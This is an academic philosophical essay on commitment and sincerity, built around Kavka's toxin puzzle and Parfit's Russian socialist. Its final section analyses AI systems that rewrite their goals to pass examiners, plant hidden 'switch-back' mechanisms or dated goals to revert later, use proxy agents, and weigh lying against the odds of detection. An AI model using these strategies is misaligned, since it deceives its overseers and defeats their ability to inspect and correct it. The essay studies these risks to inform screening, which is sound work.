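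Such a right would protect the landlord from the socialist as much as it would protect the moderate from the zealot. The socialist can reply that his later self loses only a privilege and that the peasants need the land more. The zealot can't give the tenants a comparable reason. The two cases therefore differ in what happens to the people on the estate, which a theory of personal identity doesn't cover.

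### Promising against the evidence

The young Russian never promises the peasants anything himself. If he promised them the land, with no document and no veto, it is unclear whether he could be sincere. He could be by the standard courts use for fraud, because he intends to give them the land. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) defends a stricter condition, that a promise is sincere only if the person making it believes he will keep it. Marušić argues that "I promise to come" and "I will come, I promise" are the same promise. Anyone who says "I will come" is asserting that he will, and nobody can sincerely assert what he does not believe.

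This creates a problem for some of the most important promises people make. A couple about to marry know the divorce rate and have no special reason to think themselves exceptional. Believing they will stay together for life goes against their evidence, but vowing to do so without believing it is insincere. The odds of failure don't have to be high for this problem to arise. Someone who knows that a train has a 66% chance of being on time should not flatly believe that it will be.

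Marušić answers that beliefs about our own future actions follow different rules, a view he develops in his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015). In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), he argues that when it is up to us whether to do something, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether we can rationally believe that we will. Suppose one runner has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions, while another always keeps hers but wants to run a race that admits 30% of applicants by lottery. Their odds are the same, but on Marušić's view only the first runner may believe that she will run, because she controls whether she trains, and nobody controls the result of a lottery.

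Marušić's critics think she should promise less. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, argue that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure usually promise only to try. Marušić thinks that if trying includes resisting temptation, these people have still promised against the evidence, and if it doesn't, they have committed themselves to too little. Marušić (2017), in *What's Wrong with Promising to Try?*, adds that when an action is entirely up to us, promising only to try presents our own choice as if it depended on circumstances.

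For the Russian, a promise to try would be worth very little. Once the land is his, only his own unwillingness can stop him from giving it away, so if he keeps it, he will not have tried and failed. But Marušić's own solution does not fit him well either. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with the magazine 3:AM, Marušić says he mainly wants to defend commitments to resist temptation. A smoker who relapses usually still wishes he had quit. The middle-aged Russian will not wish he had given the land away, because he will no longer accept the reasons on which the young man based his belief. Marriage falls in between, since some couples part because of temptation and others because they have come to want different lives.

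Predicting one's own conduct can look evasive. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man with a windfall who says that he will probably gamble it away, as if this were a fact about somebody else. The Russian makes a similar prediction but treats it as a problem to solve. The document and the veto change the evidence, and if they are strong enough, he can sincerely tell the peasants that they will get the land. This should satisfy both Marušić and his critics.

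### Document, veto and sincerity

The young Russian's document gives the land away automatically, so once he has lost his ideals, he has to act to stop the gift. Without the document, he could keep the land by doing nothing, and his wife would have nothing to veto. Her veto is needed because by then he would revoke the document if he could do so alone.

The veto prevents that, and would do so even if his wife had promised nothing. Her promise only concerns how she will use the veto. If she breaks her promise and consents, the peasants do not get the land, and the young man is no longer there to object.

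Once the young Russian has signed the document, his sincerity does nothing to hold him to his plan. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Luca Ferrero describes the difficulty with relying on a past decision alone, which is that we seem able to revoke a decision at will, as easily as we made it. The document would bind a cynic who had signed it to impress his socialist friends just as tightly. Sincerity matters earlier, because a man who did not care about the peasants would probably never have set up the plan. An examiner who wanted to know what would happen to the estates should therefore spend less time on the young man's opinions and more on studying the document and learning about his wife.

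His wife is the weak point in the plan, because the comfortable life that changes him may well change her too, and she has to live with him while she refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the young man has a 60% chance of losing his ideals. Without the document, the peasants get the land only if he keeps his ideals, so their chance is 40%. With the document, their chance rises to 88% if his wife has an 80% chance of refusing him, but only to 58% if she has a 30% chance.

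He could give the veto to someone firmer, such as a committee of the peasants, who would have every reason to refuse if he changed his mind. Someone with a stake in the outcome is more reliable, but also less likely to give way when the change of mind is a good one. If the zealot had given his veto to the leaders of his sect, the tenants would almost certainly have lost their homes, whereas his wife could still decide to break her word.

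## The toxin puzzle and intentions one expects to abandon

The young Russian did not trust himself to keep his ideals, so he relied on a document and on his wife. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case in which the rules forbid that sort of help. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers you a million dollars if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink it the next afternoon. You have no doubt that the scanner works. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin. You are then free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking it.

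A machine that could read what a person meant when taking an oath would have helped the judges in Baumgartner's case. But the scan in the toxin puzzle doesn't constrain what you do the next day, and the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink the toxin.

### Why the money is hard to win

You can't get the money by forming the intention at midnight while planning to change your mind in the morning, because anyone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend. A million dollars would be worth a day of illness, but that is no reason to drink the toxin, because by the afternoon the money will already be in your account or it won't, and drinking cannot change that.

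Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have won or lost the money, whatever you do then.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to.
3. You can see all this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
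5. So you cannot form the intention tonight, and you cannot win the money.

Some philosophers reject the second step, because they think you could have a good reason to drink, and others reject the fourth. Kavka defends the fourth by arguing that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. If it were instead an order that people give themselves, you could just give the order at midnight. He thinks intentions resemble beliefs in this respect. Nobody can start believing that the moon is made of cheese because someone offers her a million dollars, since the money is not evidence about the moon. In the same way, the billionaire's money is a reason to want the intention, but it is not a reason to drink.

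*The Toxin Puzzle* (1998), a chapter by Gilbert Harman with the same title as Kavka's article, notes an odd consequence. The million would be easier to earn if the billionaire paid only for drinking the toxin. Most people would then easily form the intention, drink, and spend a day in bed.

### Hired killers and promises to oneself

In the story, your son, a strategist for the Pentagon, suggests ways to force yourself to drink. You could promise to do it to someone who would never release you from the promise. You could sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would work, but your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids them. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or forgetting the main facts.

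Kavka doesn't say why the billionaire wants these rules, but the puzzle needs them because it is about whether someone can intend to do something she has no reason to do. The threat of a hitman would give her a strong reason. The young Russian's document solved his problem in much the same way, by changing what would happen if he did nothing. Hypnosis and forgetting would leave her reasons unchanged but stop her from responding to them.

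The contract allows a promise to yourself, but Kavka says this would help only those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. Anyone else can release themselves, because they are also the person the promise was made to. Levy adds that a promise made purely to get rich creates at most a practical obligation to look after your own interests, and by the afternoon pouring the toxin away serves those interests better.

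### Gauthier's case for drinking

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a rational person can win the money and will then drink the toxin. He starts from a more ordinary case, adapted from David Hume. Two neighbouring farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he will not need his neighbour's help or good opinion after his own harvest. By then, helping his neighbour would take effort and gain him nothing. His neighbour foresees this and refuses to help him, so each harvests alone.

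The farmer would have done better if he had been able to give a sincere assurance and keep it. Gauthier concludes that someone who always picks the action with the best consequences from that moment on is deliberating badly, even by selfish standards. If a person's aim is for their life to go as well as possible, a way of deliberating is rational when using it serves that aim, and its benefits include the assurances it lets them give.

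Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and avoiding the illness is worth 1. If you never form the intention to drink, you get 0. If you form it and drink, you get 99. Forming it and then not drinking would bring 100, but nobody can plan this, because planning not to drink rules out intending to drink. The best available plan therefore includes drinking. Gauthier's agent adopts that plan, passes the scan and drinks the next day.

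Gauthier knows that many readers will find this crazy, so he compares it to a case in which the billionaire would accept a physical guarantee. You would spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and at eight in the morning a time lock would release the toxin. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. Simply deciding to drink gets the same money without the night on the couch, so it ought to be even more rational. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

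The problem with the comparison is that someone tied to the couch has no choice at eight o'clock, while someone who has only made up her mind still has one and needs a reason to drink. Levy argues that Gauthier cannot supply this reason. Gauthier calls the plan rational because its result is better than that of the other available plan. By the same standard, drinking is rational only if its result is better than that of not drinking, and it is worse. Levy concludes that a rational plan can contain an irrational step. He also points out that believing it rational to drink might make you a million dollars richer without making the belief true, and Gauthier accepts that usefulness and truth are different.

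Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, show that the conflict in the toxin puzzle can also arise in other decisions. They treat forming an intention as a move in a decision tree and consider two requirements on a rational agent. The first is to choose the plan with the highest payoff. The second is that an agent who plans to form the intention to do something must also plan to do it. In the toxin case, the plan with the highest payoff is to intend to drink and then not drink, which breaks this consistency requirement. Van Hees and Roy prove that whenever forming an intention can have effects of its own, some payoffs will produce this clash. Gauthier's agent gives up a little of the payoff to keep its plans consistent.

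Levy's objection is strong against the claim that drinking is rational, but weaker against the possibility that some people deliberate in Gauthier's way. An examiner who wants to know whether a candidate will keep its word can accept one that keeps it for a bad reason.

Even this candidate has limits. Gauthier thinks it rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had made none. In one version of the harvest story, the value of mutual help to the first farmer depends on luck. He has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, compared with a certain 5 if the neighbour doesn't help him. The average is 6.4, so the assurance looks worth giving. But if he is unlucky, keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so he won't keep it. The neighbour would get 9 by harvesting alone, 10 from mutual help, and 0 if he helps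 and gets nothing back. With an 80% chance of being helped in return, he would average only 8 by helping, so he refuses.

Gauthier partly repairs this by letting the agent commit to a general policy, whose gains elsewhere can outweigh an occasional loss. He admits that this fails when a loss exceeds all the policy's gains. A faction that receives a galaxy in return for a promise is in a better position than the farmer, since a galaxy with a restriction on it is usually still worth more than no galaxy. So the faction would have a reason to keep its promise as long as its goals stayed roughly the same.

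### Bratman's test of regret

The American philosopher Michael Bratman, known for arguing that plans are central to how people organise their lives, disagrees with Gauthier that a rational person would drink the toxin. He discusses the puzzle in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009), a chapter first printed in 1998. Levy reports that Bratman rejects the principle that an action must be rational if it was rational to intend it and everything has turned out as expected. By the afternoon, the money is already settled, and the person's only remaining choice is whether to make herself ill. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the objection that tying a person to the previous night's ranking of her options makes her resemble "a machine that is locked into the plan".

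Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman still wants to allow for people who rightly stick to an intention when, at that moment, they would rather not. Bratman proposes that a person should stick to a resolution if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad that she had and would regret it if she hadn't. A smoker who has resolved to quit but wants a cigarette meets this condition. The toxin drinker doesn't, because once she was ill she would not be glad that she had drunk something she could have poured away without losing any money, and she would not have regretted pouring it away.

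Gauthier could answer that the agent would be glad to be the kind of person who drinks the toxin, because only that kind of person gets the million dollars. But she can be glad of that and still wish she had not drunk it.

Bratman's no-regret condition explains why people should hold out against a temptation that will pass, because they would later regret giving in. It is harder to say whose regret should count when a person's values change. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who intends to give away the land he will inherit, but knows his ideals may fade. If they do, he will not regret keeping the land in middle age, so the condition gives him no reason to carry out his earlier plan.

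According to Levy, Bratman also thinks that the million dollars is a good reason to make oneself intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to intend to drink it. On that view, the offer gives people a reason to find a hypnotist who can give them the intention, which may be why the billionaire's contract forbids hiring one.

### A man who can win

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, asks whether Kavka correctly explains why ordinary people would fail. He makes the contest stricter by requiring winners to be convinced at midnight that they will have no reason to drink. This excludes people with a heroic commitment to carrying out all their intentions, because that commitment would give them a reason to drink.

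In Mele's example, a man called Ted wins the money. An evil genius is determined that Ted will drink every non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him. If Ted won't drink one on purpose, the genius will make him drink it by mistake or in his sleep. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and collect the money. Although he has no reason to drink it, he also has no reason to give up the intention, because giving it up would not save him from the illness.

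If the story is coherent, Kavka was wrong to say that intentions always rest on reasons for the intended act. Ted differs from everyone else because he is sure he will drink. Mele thinks ordinary people fail because they are convinced that, when the time comes, they won't even try. He mentions a modest rule that would explain this, that nobody can intend to do something while believing that she will not, or probably will not, do it. Ordinary people still can't win under this explanation, but unlike in Kavka's, their belief that they won't drink is what stops them directly. Their lack of a reason to drink matters because it produces that belief.

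Mele reports Kavka's suggestion that some real people might resemble Ted. A president, for example, might be convinced that his country would retaliate against a nuclear attack whatever he did, because communications would fail and the surviving generals would ignore an order to hold back. He could sincerely intend to retaliate, even if he saw no reason to do it once deterrence had failed, but his intention would not make retaliation more likely. Ted's intention also makes no difference to the outcome, since the toxin would end up inside him without it. An examiner who cared about the drinking could use the genius instead of paying Ted a million to intend it.

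### Sincerity by forgetting

The contract has to forbid forgetting because you could win the money that way. Suppose you arrange to forget that the money comes whether or not you drink. At midnight you think you must drink to get the million, so you intend to drink, and the scanner correctly detects the intention. In the morning you find the money in your account, read the contract again and discover that you don't have to drink. That discovery changes your mind, so you don't have to plan the change at midnight.

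Forgetting the terms of the deal makes a candidate unreliable, but Mele describes a kind of forgetting that makes it almost certain to perform. You arrange to have the toxin in tomorrow's tea and to forget that it is there. At midnight you still know that you will drink it by accident, so you can intend to drink it in that way, and the next day you do.

Self-deception is harder to time. A man who convinces himself that he ought to drink will pass the scan, but if he still believes it in the afternoon, he will drink and be ill. To avoid this, he must lose the belief after midnight, but he can't be counting on that at midnight without losing the intention. Gauthier considers a farmer who tries this with his neighbour. Gauthier doubts that anyone can arrange to hold one view of what is rational now and another later. If someone could, the neighbour would presumably realise it and give no weight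 even to a sincere assurance. The neighbour is harder to satisfy than the billionaire because he needs actual help with his harvest.

Someone who has forgotten the terms, or has deceived himself about them, is telling the truth when he says at midnight that he intends to drink the toxin. If he was dishonest, he was dishonest earlier, when he set out to be paid for an intention he hoped to lose. As with the hidden timer, the evidence is in the candidate's history, which might include a receipt from a hypnotist or a memory gap that covers the terms of the deal.

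### Scanning the factions

The faction with the hidden timer passed a test of what it wanted at the time. Kavka's argument suggests a stricter test, in which examiners with a perfect scanner check whether the faction intends to keep its galaxy free of suffering minds for the next thousand years. A faction that knows about the timer and means to leave it running expects to fill the galaxy with suffering minds. It can hate suffering today, but it cannot clear-sightedly intend to prevent suffering that it expects to cause. It would have to destroy the timer to pass honestly. If it left the timer running, it could pass only by forgetting the timer, deceiving itself about it, or altering its own goals further.

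If Gauthier is right, some candidates that pass this stricter test will also do what they intended, though nothing forces them to. They have an incentive to become agents that follow through on their intentions. In Parfit's (2001) summary of this part of Gauthier's reasoning, other people exclude those they expect to break their promises, so it is better to be trustworthy and be included.

The strength of the incentive depends on the test. Suppose a grant is worth *G*, keeping the promise means giving up *C*, and a liar passes with probability *q*. A candidate that means its promise and keeps it gets *G* − *C*, while a liar can expect *qG*. Keeping the promise is better for the candidate when the share of the grant it gives up, *C*/*G*, is less than the chance of catching a liar, 1 − *q*. If avoiding a day's illness is worth $10,000, *C*/*G* is only 1%, and sincerity is better unless the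 scanner misses more than 99% of liars. If keeping the promise about suffering minds means a faction gives up 60% of what the galaxy is worth to it, the examiners have to catch more than 60% of liars before Gauthier's reasoning gives it any selfish motive to be sincere. Gauthier says he is writing only about situations in which sincerity serves the agent better than deception.

Kavka and Gauthier both discuss an agent who looks ahead, reasons well and wants the same things the next day. The toxin drinker, for example, dislikes illness as much at midnight as in the afternoon. Gauthier says in a footnote that he is leaving aside changes of mind that come from altered values. Most people who pass a real test and later act differently do not fit this description. Kavka's argument applies only to people who foresee that they will have no reason to follow through, so it is compatible with Baumgartner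 sincerely intending, in 1932, to stay loyal.

Other people, told that they must intend to drink, form the intention without thinking about the afternoon, and the next morning they notice that they have no reason to go through with it. Some keep their word out of pride or habit, without ever having compared one plan with another. Many are unsure whether they will follow through. Under Mele's modest rule, only people who think they probably won't follow through are unable to form the intention, so a candidate who gives herself a 60% chance can still form it. If candidates like her judge their chances accurately, four in ten of them will not do what they intended.

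Examiners could at least help candidates think more clearly before testing them. They could explain the whole timetable, including that nobody will take the money back, and scan the candidates after they have had a night to think about it. This should screen out many who formed the intention hastily. It would also screen out some who would have drunk the toxin out of unreflective decency if nobody had prompted them to ask what they would gain from drinking it.

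## An AI that rewrites its goals to pass and may switch back

In the toxin puzzle, the billionaire's contract forbids hiring a hypnotist, who could give you the intention to drink. An AI that can edit its own software could change its intentions without a hypnotist. If examiners admit only candidates that care about human welfare, the AI can make itself care, and even examiners who read its goals perfectly would find that it does. But an AI with clear goals would normally have a strong reason not to change them.

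### Why an AI would usually protect its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro (2007) claims that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected number. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an AI that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The AI would then work against what it used to want, so an AI that can foresee such a change has a reason to prevent it.

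Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity. The argument does not cover the means to those goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it finds better ones. Bostrom thinks a software agent that can copy itself and switch bodies may care more about keeping its goals than about the survival of any particular copy.

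The argument works because the AI judges a new goal by its current one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It still wants paperclips when it decides, so it chooses whichever goal would lead to more of them, which is probably the one it has. For the same reason, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder.

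It is less certain how often real systems would reason this way. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper that an ordinary AI design could end up with such drives, a weaker claim than that it very likely would. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's argument that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards particular choices without guaranteeing them, though he still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), staying alive can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. Similarly, an agent with two goals might give up one to get much more of the other. How an agent evaluates its future also matters, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves theorems about this.

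### When changing goals pays

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might drop a goal that takes up more memory than it is worth. It might want to have certain values, as a person might want to become compassionate. It might change its goals to please or annoy other agents who have preferences about them. And if others can see its goals and treat it accordingly, it might change them to influence how it is treated.

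The last of these matters most for screening. An agent may miss good deals because nobody trusts it to do its part. Bostrom suggests that it could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let its partners check that it has done so. Agents that can do this openly could enforce deals among themselves without police. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a version that involves threats, in which an AI adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even revenge that does it more harm than good, and shows the new function to potential attackers.

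*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives examples of agents that would change their goals under pressure. An AI on the losing side of a war would rather accept new goals that keep part of its old ones than be destroyed. AI criminals might agree to be "rehabilitated" by adding respect for the law to their goals to avoid prison. Such an AI might be able to prove that it had changed, whereas a human prisoner can only tell the parole board that he has.

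### The paperclip maximizer reforms

Miller and colleagues tell a longer story about an AI in this position. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. They argue that the thesis fails in some environments, because a more intelligent AI would see more reasons to change its goals.

In the story, programmers tell a fairly simple AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself to about human level. The programmers worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips, but they also expect it to make them rich and famous, so they ask it how to calm their fears. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared being turned off, and the programmers would probably realize this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to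 what the programmers want. It expects this to produce more paperclips, because an AI that cares half as much about paperclips and stays on will make more than one that the programmers turn off.

Later it realizes that people outside the laboratory might turn it off too. It changes its goals again, giving equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. When the programmers worry that it is only pretending, it makes its code easier for humans to read.

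In a published peer review of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, a reviewer asked why the AI could not simply mislead people. In the published story, the AI has considered this and decided that they would probably catch it. If its examiners had been worse at detecting deception, the same reasoning would have led it to lie instead of changing its goals.

Eventually the AI becomes powerful enough to do as it likes with humanity. With its original goal, it would now turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It knows that its past self would most have liked to keep the old goal, fool the programmers and turn on them later. The next best plan would have been to reform sincerely and hide a mechanism that later restored the old goal. The AI remembers that it didn't do this and was too stupid to manage it, but its past self could have forged those memories. So it uses a lot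 of computing power to search for the mechanism. It considers destroying itself in case it reverts, but decides that this is too unlikely to justify it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI deciding whether to destroy itself initially sees a 10% chance that it has a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goals. A search that would find half of all such mechanisms finds nothing, which lowers the chance to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If destroying itself has a value of zero, the AI should do it only if reverting would be more than 18 times as bad as continuing without reverting would be good. Examiners considering an irrevocable grant have to make a similar calculation with less knowledge of the code.

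### Three conditions for changing one's goals

Miller and colleagues say that three conditions probably account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

1. The AI expects to do better, by the standard of its old goals, if it changes them.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its goals, at least in part.

The first condition is probably enough by itself, but it will usually hold only if the other two do. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goals, since it would not need anyone's goodwill. So would an AI whose goals nobody could observe, because others would treat it the same whatever it wanted. Screening can therefore give an AI a reason to change its goals only while it still needs other agents and they can at least partly observe those goals.

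Another reviewer found the first condition contradictory, because if helping people leads to more paperclips, the AI could help people and still want only paperclips. Miller and colleagues reply that changing its goals is one of the things the AI can do, and that others may respond to its goals as well as its behavior. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot you unless you change yours, however well you behave. The reviewer accepted the example but doubted that it showed anything general, and wondered how reliable such scans could be.

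An AI that can rewrite its goals could also win the prize in the toxin puzzle by making itself want to drink the toxin. If the change lasts, it will have a reason to drink when the time comes.

The reviewer who asked about misleading people also pointed out that some agents might not need new goals. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when breaking that policy would now serve its goals better. Like Gauthier's toxin drinker, it could make a promise and keep it, while still wanting only paperclips. The reviewer thought this could undermine the whole argument, and Miller and colleagues left it out of the paper. The objection is good where partners want a promise kept and can recognize this kind of agent, but following the theory does not help a candidate whose examiners insist that it care about people.

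### Why reputation stops working

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, the AI gains nothing by paying. Gauthier's retiring farmer faces the same problem with his neighbor. An agent that expects to make many more deals would normally pay the reward to protect its reputation.

Suppose paying Alice the reward would cost the AI 10, and cheating her would cost it 40 in lost deals later, so it pays her. Now suppose that after cheating her, it could rewrite its goals so that it hated breaking promises and prove this to its next partners, all at a cost of 5. Cheating Alice would then save 10 and cost only 5, so the AI would cheat her and become honest afterwards. Being able to become trustworthy later therefore gives the AI a reason to cheat Alice now, and she won't help if she foresees this.

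The AI can solve this by becoming honest before it deals with Alice. Miller and colleagues think that failing to do so would look suspicious. They compare becoming honest to casting a spell that forces you to tell the truth. If everyone knew you could cast it before a first date or a criminal trial, they would wonder why you hadn't.

But an AI that can rewrite its goals once can do so again. The reviewer who doubted the first condition also noted that seeing an agent's goals now may not help predict what it does next if it can change them in between. Miller and colleagues answer that others could partly predict the changes, because the AI would make them to influence others. This may not reassure the people who admitted the AI, since they might correctly predict that it will change its goals again when somebody more powerful asks.

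In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and both adopt goals that give half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave them with 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce no paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. By their shared goals, war is worth 20 and giving in is worth 30, so they give in. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, though it agreed to both changes and each made sense by the goals it had at the time.

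To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximizer should include in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would leave it worse off by the standard of its original goal. This protects paperclips but does nothing for the thumbtack maximizer, whose partner might drop thumbtacks as soon as that led to more paperclips. The thumbtack maximizer would want a different rule, such as one requiring its own consent to further changes. Proposals for jointly built AI enforcers try to supply such rules.

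The story ends with thousands of AIs competing for the universe's resources. Each gives up a little more of its original goals to become a more attractive ally, until they all have almost the same utility function. Most give a little weight to both paperclips and human welfare. An AI could therefore reform sincerely, plant no hidden mechanism, and still end up caring very little about the people who first trusted it.

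### What a hidden mechanism is worth

Miller and colleagues call the hidden mechanism a "switch-back" and imagine it as a computer virus near the AI's code. It has to work against the AI's will, because the reformed AI will not want its old goals back. Whether this planned reversion is worth attempting depends on how likely the examiners are to find the mechanism.

Suppose that, by the standard of the AI's original goal, exclusion is worth 0, reforming for good is worth 50, and passing the test and then reverting is worth 100. The examiners find a planted mechanism for reverting with probability *d*, and they exclude any candidate in which they find one. Planting the mechanism is then worth (1 − *d*) × 100 on average, which is more than the 50 from lasting reform only if *d* is below one half.

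Now suppose that the reformed AI also searches for the mechanism after it has passed, and has an even chance of finding and deleting it. If the examiners miss the mechanism, the original goal gets 50 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 75. Planting it is worthwhile only if (1 − *d*) × 75 is more than 50, so *d* must be below one third. More generally, if the reformed AI finds the mechanism with probability *f*, *d* must be below (1 − *f*) / (2 − *f*), which is only about 9% when *f* = 0.9.

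The threshold also depends on how much the original goal gets from an honest deal. Planting the mechanism pays only if the examiners' chance of finding it is below these figures:

| Value of lasting reform to the original goal | Reformed AI never finds the mechanism | Reformed AI finds it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 10% | 5% |

An AI that can get 90 by reforming permanently has little to gain from cheating, so even a weak test will deter it. An AI that can get only 10 that way will cheat unless the test is very good. Bargainers can therefore make up for a weak test by offering the AI better terms, if they can find a compromise that gives both sides most of what they want.

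A better test can also change how AIs cheat. Suppose the examiners catch 95% of AIs that only pretend to have reformed, but find only 20% of hidden mechanisms for restoring the original goal later. Judged by that goal, pretending is worth 5, while planting a mechanism is worth 60, even if the reformed AI later finds half of the mechanisms the examiners miss. An AI that would have lied to worse examiners will now plant a mechanism and then reform sincerely.

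### Did the AI lie?

On the day of the test, the AI truthfully says that it cares about human welfare. As with the toxin drinker who arranges to forget the terms, any dishonesty came earlier. The original AI may never have told the examiners anything false, but it tried to make them believe something false. Similarly, if a smuggler hides drugs in a stranger's suitcase and the stranger truthfully tells a customs officer that she packed nothing illegal, the smuggler has deceived the officer without speaking to him.

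The smuggler and the stranger are two people, but the AI is one program throughout. Bostrom suggests that when software minds can swap memories and bodies, it may make more sense to tell them apart by their final values. On that view, the paperclip maximizer left before the test and comes back after it, and the agent that the examiners met took no part in the plan. On the ordinary view, a single agent carried out the whole plan, which included making itself sincere. Someone deceived the examiners on either view, but the candidate in front of them did so only on the ordinary one.

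Examiners could judge the candidate's present state or the whole plan, and the better standard depends on what they are deciding. If they are assigning blame, the present state matters a great deal. The reformed AI would have stopped the plot if it had known about it, so punishing it seems unfair. If they are deciding whether to hand over a galaxy, they have to judge the whole plan, because the galaxy will go to whatever the AI becomes.

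Deterrence is another reason to look at the whole plan. Examiners who exclude a reformed AI because of a hidden mechanism are excluding an agent that wishes them well. But the threat of exclusion was meant to deter the original AI, which still wanted to make paperclips when it decided whether to plant the mechanism. If examiners admitted every sincere candidate, that threat would disappear. After a reversion, the two standards no longer conflict. The AI that holds the galaxy has the same goals as the one that planned to get it, and its sincerity in between is hardly an excuse.

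The AI in the story reformed to avoid being turned off. If it had planted nothing to switch its goals back, examiners judging its whole plan might still hold that motive against it, but Bostrom's human example suggests they shouldn't. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. If they do, their original reasons matter little. A selfish motive for reform is a reason to search harder for a mechanism that would reverse it, but if there is none, the reform may be as good as any other.

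The examiners may also ask the reformed AI whether it will revert. If it only suspects a hidden mechanism, as the AI in the story does, the honest answer is that it doesn't think it will revert but can't rule it out.

### What inspectors would have to examine

A test for planned reversion has to cover the AI's current utility function and anything that could change it later. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit to a program that reads their code and reports only their utility functions. This would protect their other secrets, but it would also pass an AI with a timer elsewhere in its code set to restore its old goals.

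An honest AI might have good reasons to refuse to reveal all its code, even if the code contains no mechanism for switching back to old goals. In another of the paper's examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and only raids the fields if he can't tell. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and always raids, so the AI loses 20. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal a weak one. The castle is then destroyed half the time, for an average loss of 50.

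The mechanism that restores the old goals need not be in the AI's own code. Omohundro says in his talk that an AI with a built-in revulsion to modifying itself could build proxy agents to do the work. He was discussing how an AI might get around a ban on self-improvement, but a proxy could also keep a copy of the old goals and restore them after the test. Inspectors would have to examine whatever the AI had built, hired or copied beforehand.

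An AI could also do without a mechanism by adopting a goal with a date in it, such as promoting human welfare until the year 3000 and making paperclips after that. Miller and colleagues note that an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true, and another if it is false, need not change its utility function when someone settles the question. Likewise, the AI with the dated goal never changes its goal. If it tells the examiners only that it cares about human welfare, it is misrepresenting its values, and a complete reading of its utility function would show this.

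Watching the AI's behavior would not reveal the date or the timer. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's actions tend to reveal its goals and that hiding them puts the agent at a disadvantage, but a reformed AI has nothing to hide before it reverts, because it acts well for the right reasons. Its history is better evidence, especially records that other people kept and the AI could not edit.

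### Why the reformed AI might help

The reformed AI may help the inspectors look for the mechanism, because it has the same reason to want the mechanism found as the reformed faction had for wanting to destroy its timer. Miller and colleagues predict that many AIs would take precautions against their own past selves. A reformed AI could also keep searching for years after the inspectors leave.

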